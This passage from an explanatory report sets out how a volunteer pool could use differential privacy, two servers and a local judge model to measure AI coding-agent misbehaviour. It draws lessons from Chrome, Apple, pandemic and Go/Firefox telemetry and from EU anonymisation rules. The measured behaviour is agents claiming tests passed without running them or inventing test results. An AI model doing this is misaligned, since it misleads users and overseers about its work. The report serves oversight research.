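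The epidemiologists' complaints about the CDC suggest a reasonable compromise. The organiser could show the provider the figures before publication and ask for help interpreting them, but set a deadline, perhaps two weeks, after which it publishes the alarm whether or not anyone has explained it. If a behaviour is destroying people's files, two weeks is too long, and the organiser should warn users at once and say that the cause is still unknown.

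## Running the programme: lessons from software telemetry

An organiser who has chosen a judge, two servers and an alarm still has to persuade people to install the software and leave it running for months. AI researchers have little experience of this, but software companies have a lot from collecting telemetry, the usage data that a program sends to its maker. Several have collected it with the private methods described above. Some of these projects lost useful signals in the noise, and others worked well technically but upset users.

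### Chrome's fixed noisy answer

Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage without the user's permission. Google wanted to know how common this was in Chrome, but a homepage can reveal a lot about the user. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the system Google built, in which each browser adds noise to its own report.

As in the earlier example of weekly reports, fresh noise each time gradually gives away an answer that stays the same. RAPPOR prevents this by adding noise in two steps:

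1. The first time a device has to report a value, it draws a noisy version of that value and stores it. From then on it uses the stored version in place of the truth.
2. For every report, the device adds fresh noise to the stored version and sends the result.

Suppose a pool asked Ruth's device every week whether her employer bans a certain agent. After ten years, an observer could work out the stored answer, but there was a one-in-four chance that the device stored a false answer at the start. All the reports together reveal no more than one ordinary randomised response would. The fresh noise in step 2 helps prevent the reports from identifying the device. A long answer, such as a web address, becomes a long row of noisy bits, and if the device sent the same row every day, that row would identify it.

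To report a homepage, Chrome turned the address into a row of 128 bits and added noise to each bit. Google added up the rows and tested which of 8,616 candidate addresses could explain the totals. About 14 million users who had opted in reported each day, and an address had to be the homepage of roughly 14,000 of them to stand out from the noise. Fewer than 0.5% of the candidates stood out, but they accounted for about 85% of all homepages. They included 31 domains that Google had not expected, though not all of these were necessarily malicious. Privacy loss was limited to ε = 0.53 for one report and about 2 for any number of reports about the same homepage.

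The fixed answer works only if the true answer stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme case of a survey that asks people every day for their age in days. Whether an agent made a false claim is also a new fact each week, so a pool would still have to divide its privacy budget among the weeks. It could use fixed answers for background facts, such as which agent someone mainly uses.

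After three years, dozens of engineers had used RAPPOR for hundreds of purposes, and it was processing up to billions of reports a day. But Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Prochlo* that developers could not get a useful signal from it in a substantial fraction of cases. With a billion reports, the noise is at least on the order of 32,000 reports (the square root of a billion) and in practice about ten times that, so a signal present in a million reports could go unnoticed.

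Developers also found the system hard to set up and the results hard to interpret, because they could not look at individual reports to see what had gone wrong. Some testers of early Chrome versions had agreed to send fuller data, but it arrived through a different system and was hard to compare with the noisy totals. A pool can avoid this problem by running the same judge, with the same report format, on the sessions that volunteers share with researchers.

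RAPPOR ran from 2014 to 2019 and covered more than 200 metrics, according to Mironov's *Differential Privacy in the Industry*. Its replacement was sometimes less private. Kochi's *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (2018) stopped RAPPOR from collecting figures on two old web features because Chrome was by then using UKM, which records usage by web address and does not rely on randomised response. A private system that gives poor answers may not last, and its users may end up with less privacy than they would have had under a slightly weaker guarantee.

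### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in 2016 that its devices would add local noise to some usage data, but it did not publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by reverse-engineering the code, changing its settings and watching what their computers prepared to send. Each item had an ε of only 1 or 2, but Apple allowed several items a day, so the daily privacy loss could add up to more.

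| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | ε allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The Mac software did not yet report links into apps, so its actual maximum privacy loss was 6 a day. On the iOS version examined, it was 14. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then report 20 within two days. Apple also renewed the allowance daily without an overall limit. At 16 a day, the losses add up to 5,840 a year, which gives no practical guarantee of privacy. Most people probably lost far less privacy than this, since few would use the full allowance and Apple attached no user or device identifiers to the reports.

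Users could open the reports on their own devices, but the reports were mostly rows of encoded digits. The researchers praised Apple for deploying the method and several safeguards, including a fixed maximum ε for each item. They mainly objected that nobody could make an informed decision about joining. Apple could also weaken the protection without telling anyone, and in a test version of iOS 11 the daily ε allowance had already grown by at least 29.

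Apple has since published settings, and Ted's list gives the daily values mentioned earlier. Apple still adds noise on the device. In 2025 it described a way to improve its AI features using invented emails. A model writes the emails, and the devices of people who share analytics send a noisy vote for the one most like their own recent messages. The real messages stay on the device.

### Two servers during the pandemic

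During the Covid-19 pandemic, iPhones and Android phones could warn people who had spent time near someone infected. Health departments wanted to know how many warnings the phones showed and how many people opened them, so they could adjust how close and how long a contact had to be to trigger a warning. But to the extent that people trusted the system, they did so because it kept such information from governments.

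Apple, Google and several partners therefore built Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, which some US states began using around the end of 2020. If the owner opted in, the phone added noise to its answers and used Prio to split them between two servers. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit best known for its free website certificates, ran one server, and the National Cancer Institute ran the other. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combined the sums for the health departments.

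The US exposure notification analytics are the closest precedent for the two-server pool, and they worked across several states. Running them took five organisations, including two of the world's richest companies, and they answered only a few simple questions. For a volunteer group, the agreements between server operators will probably take longer than the programming. The analytics were no longer needed after the exposure notification system shut down in May 2023, when the public health emergency ended. Engineers from the Internet Security Research Group later drew on the experience to help write DAP.

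### Go and Firefox on the question of permission

In February 2023 Russ Cox, who then led Google's work on the programming language Go, proposed adding telemetry to Go's tools. The tools would count only events on a public list, such as the use of a particular feature, and Google would publish the reports it received. Cox planned to turn the telemetry on by default. Many developers objected strongly, often because they thought a programming tool should not contact Google unless told to. Within weeks Cox changed the design to opt-in.

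Go has worked this way since version 1.23, released in August 2024. The tools keep counts on the user's disk and upload them only if the user opts in. Users can view the counts at any time, and a public website shows the pooled data. Go relies on collecting only harmless counts and doesn't use differential privacy. That approach would not be enough for a question about leaked client files.

Cox had argued that the Go team needed reports from only a small random sample of machines, and the arithmetic is sound. About 16,600 random reports are enough to estimate any share to within one percentage point 99% of the time, and this hardly depends on how many users there are. With a million users, each machine would have to report less than once a year, so the scheme would resemble the rotating groups suggested earlier for a private pool.

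However, a margin of one percentage point is too coarse for a behaviour that affects 1% of users. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of a point, with the same confidence, would take about 66,000 reports. The argument also assumes a random sample of all users. Making Go's telemetry opt-in addressed the objection, but Go could then sample only volunteers, so its figures became less representative.

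In July 2024 Mozilla released Firefox 128 with an experimental feature, on by default, that let advertisers count how many people responded to an advertisement without learning who they were. Mozilla and the Internet Security Research Group were to run the feature's two servers, and the design added noise to the totals. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, defended the default by arguing that a pop-up asking people to judge such a complicated system would not give them a meaningful choice, but he accepted that the company should have explained the feature better.

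In September the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority, arguing that Mozilla should have told users about the feature and asked for their consent. Mozilla replied that the trial was limited to its own website for developers. The prototype does not seem to have become a regular part of Firefox.

Holley's argument about pop-ups is partly persuasive, since most people can't judge a proof about secret shares. But they can decide whether they want their browser to help advertisers at all, and Mozilla made that decision for them.

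### Decisions for a pool of agent users

A pool's operators should get users' permission before collecting data. The judge reads whole transcripts, which is much more intrusive than counting how often a feature runs, and people who found it running on their computers without permission would be right to be angry. Default collection would give a more representative sample, but inviting a random sample of users to join recovers part of that advantage.

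Participants should see every report before their device sends it, in words rather than encoded digits, such as "This week your device will answer: no." But if people can block a report after seeing it, those whose agents did something embarrassing will block more often, so a missing report will be some evidence of a yes. The device could instead send a no whenever its owner refuses to report a yes. The servers would then receive a report either way, but the measured rate would be a little too low. If owners refused one yes in ten, a true rate of 1% would be measured as 0.9%.

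The organiser should publish every question, its dates and the ε it used, and could add an entry to OpenDP's public registry. But a limit enforced in software is stronger than a promise on a website. Mironov lists who keeps the privacy budget among the problems with centrally stored data. For a pool, the device is probably the best place to keep it. Devices in Meta's system already reject questions with weak privacy settings. A pool's devices could also add up the ε they have used and refuse further questions once they reach the year's limit.

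Meta's software runs when the phone is idle and stops at a daily limit on computing and data use, according to Srinivas and colleagues. A pool needs such limits even more, because a language model reading long transcripts can drain a laptop's battery, and people will uninstall software that slows their work.

Someone other than the researchers should approve new questions. Mironov also mentions mission creep and business pressure. A pool that starts by counting tests that agents didn't run could easily move on to measuring how many hours people work, which employers would pay to know. Under a rule in Chromium's public settings file, engineers needed explicit approval to use a lower-noise setting meant for metrics with fewer than 500,000 reports a day. A pool could have a panel of participants and outsiders approve every question, and require a larger majority for anything that weakens privacy.

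Each question should also have an end date. Without one, an organiser tends to keep collecting because the system is already there. The pool should stop early if someone breaks into a server, or if so many people leave that the result would be useless.

Participants should get something in return, as they did in AI-Wrapped. The device already has a record of which of its owner's sessions the judge flagged, so it can show them a private list of claims to check without any loss of privacy. But seeing the list could change the behaviour being measured. Someone who learns in week 2 that the agent invented a test result may start telling it to run the tests, and later reports would then describe a more careful user. In a short study, the device should show the full list only at the end.

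### When a total counts as anonymous

European data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, so an organiser needs to know when Ruth's answer stops being personal. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
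- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a meaningful conclusion about a particular person that general knowledge would not support.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the organiser has to investigate further. The risk of identifying someone does not have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

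Totals are not automatically anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In another example, a manager learns that everyone in the team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, which reveals that every team member is critical of it. A pool would likewise reveal every participant's answer if it published an exact figure for a firm where all eight participants had answered yes.

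To test for inference, the EDPB suggests comparing what someone could conclude from the published data with what they could conclude if one person's records had been left out. This is essentially the comparison between x and x′ in the definition of differential privacy. General conclusions about an agent's users do not turn the total into personal data, because a study without Ruth would support the same conclusions. A yearly ε of 1 and a large pool should therefore satisfy the third criterion, although the draft's comparison is less exact than a mathematical limit.

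The EDPB points out that encryption is reversible by design, and that a person can be identifiable even when different organisations hold the pieces needed to identify them. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. If the operators of two servers have only promised not to share their data, the individual reports they hold may therefore still be personal data. It is safest to treat every report as personal data until the servers have added it to the total and deleted it.

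Anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so the organiser needs a legal basis for it, must tell people about it, and must keep a record of how it tested the result. For people who have not consented but whose emails Ruth's agent has read, the organiser might rely on its legitimate interest in the research. The EDPB counts immediate anonymisation and deletion in favour of such a claim. Using details about someone's health requires a further exemption. A first study would avoid much of this trouble by covering only coding sessions.

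Anthropic assessed the data from its 2026 pilot against the same three criteria, and warns that readers can sometimes infer a small group that has been left out of a table. If a table of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the missing conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it exposes someone. It also counts revealing an organisation's secret plans as a harm, and a pool should do the same, although the GDPR protects only people.

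These rules may still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The German law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that the EU is also discussing the definition of personal data as part of a wider reform, the Digital Omnibus.

### Devices, employers and providers

The judge has to read files on Ruth's computer, even if the published total is anonymous. The EU's ePrivacy rules generally require consent for this unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for, and the rules apply whether or not the files contain personal data. This is another reason to make the pool opt-in.

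A study that includes work sessions should get consent from both Ruth and her employer. The employer usually owns the code and may have promised its customers to keep it confidential. Ruth's own consent is still necessary because employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their boss. The researchers should never tell the employer who joined. A simpler option is to let each participant choose folders with personal or open-source projects and have the judge ignore everything else, but the results then don't cover work inside companies.

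Providers' terms usually let users keep what an agent writes, but many forbid using it to develop competing AI models. Running a judge over saved logs seems unlikely to break such a rule, because it doesn't develop a model. Training the judge on those logs is riskier, so a cautious organiser would use an existing model and change only its instructions. A lawyer should still check the current terms of every agent the study covers.

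### A specimen protocol for ten weeks

The following plan is for a first study by a volunteer group and a university. The numbers are illustrative, but they fit together.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent tell the user that tests had passed when the log shows no test run? |
| Participants | 10,000 adults who use a coding agent in most weeks |
| Recruitment | The maker of a popular code editor shows an invitation to 100,000 randomly chosen users; about 10% accept |
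| Identity check | The university's registrar gives each person one blind-signed credential per week |
| Sessions covered | Personal and open-source projects, in folders the participant selects |
| Preparation | 200 separate volunteers share sessions for writing the definition; the judge is tested on 200 planted cases |
| Judge | One small open-weight model, unchanged throughout, plus a program that searches for test commands; it runs only when the computer is idle |
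| Week 1 | Devices judge an invented transcript and send a test report; no real session counts |
| Weeks 2–9 | Each device judges one randomly chosen session a week |
| Checking | The owner of a flagged session sees the claim and the log, and has three days to confirm the flag |
| Report | Yes if the owner confirms; no in every other case, including weeks without a session |
| Servers | The university runs one and an independent non-profit the other, with separate staff and hosting |
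| Deletion | Each server deletes individual reports once it has added up the week, and keeps only its running sum |
| Publication | One total for all eight weeks, with no breakdown by agent |
| Privacy guarantee | ε = 1 and δ = 0 for all of a participant's answers together; the number of participants is public |
| Noise | Each server adds Laplace noise once, with a standard deviation of 11.3 |
| Approval | The university's ethics board and a panel of five, including two participants; no new questions during the study |
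| Early stop | A break-in at either server, fewer than 5,000 reports two weeks running, or a vote of the panel |
| Week 10 | The organiser publishes the result, code, definition and judge's error rates; participants get their private list of flagged claims, and the software removes itself |

Publishing a single total adds less noise to the overall count than publishing eight weekly totals would. One participant can add at most eight to the single total, so the combined noise from both servers has a standard deviation of 16. Under the same guarantee, each weekly total would contain that much noise, and the noise in their sum would have a standard deviation of about 45.

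Suppose the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 80% of cases. The 80,000 reports would then contain about 640 confirmed cases, or 0.8%, and dividing that by the 80% catch rate gives 1%. If the owners check their flags correctly and the cases are spread fairly evenly among them, the 95% interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.1%. This includes the uncertainty about the judge but not the effect of who chose to join. The organiser should state next to the result that 80 fake participants, each answering yes every week, could have doubled it.
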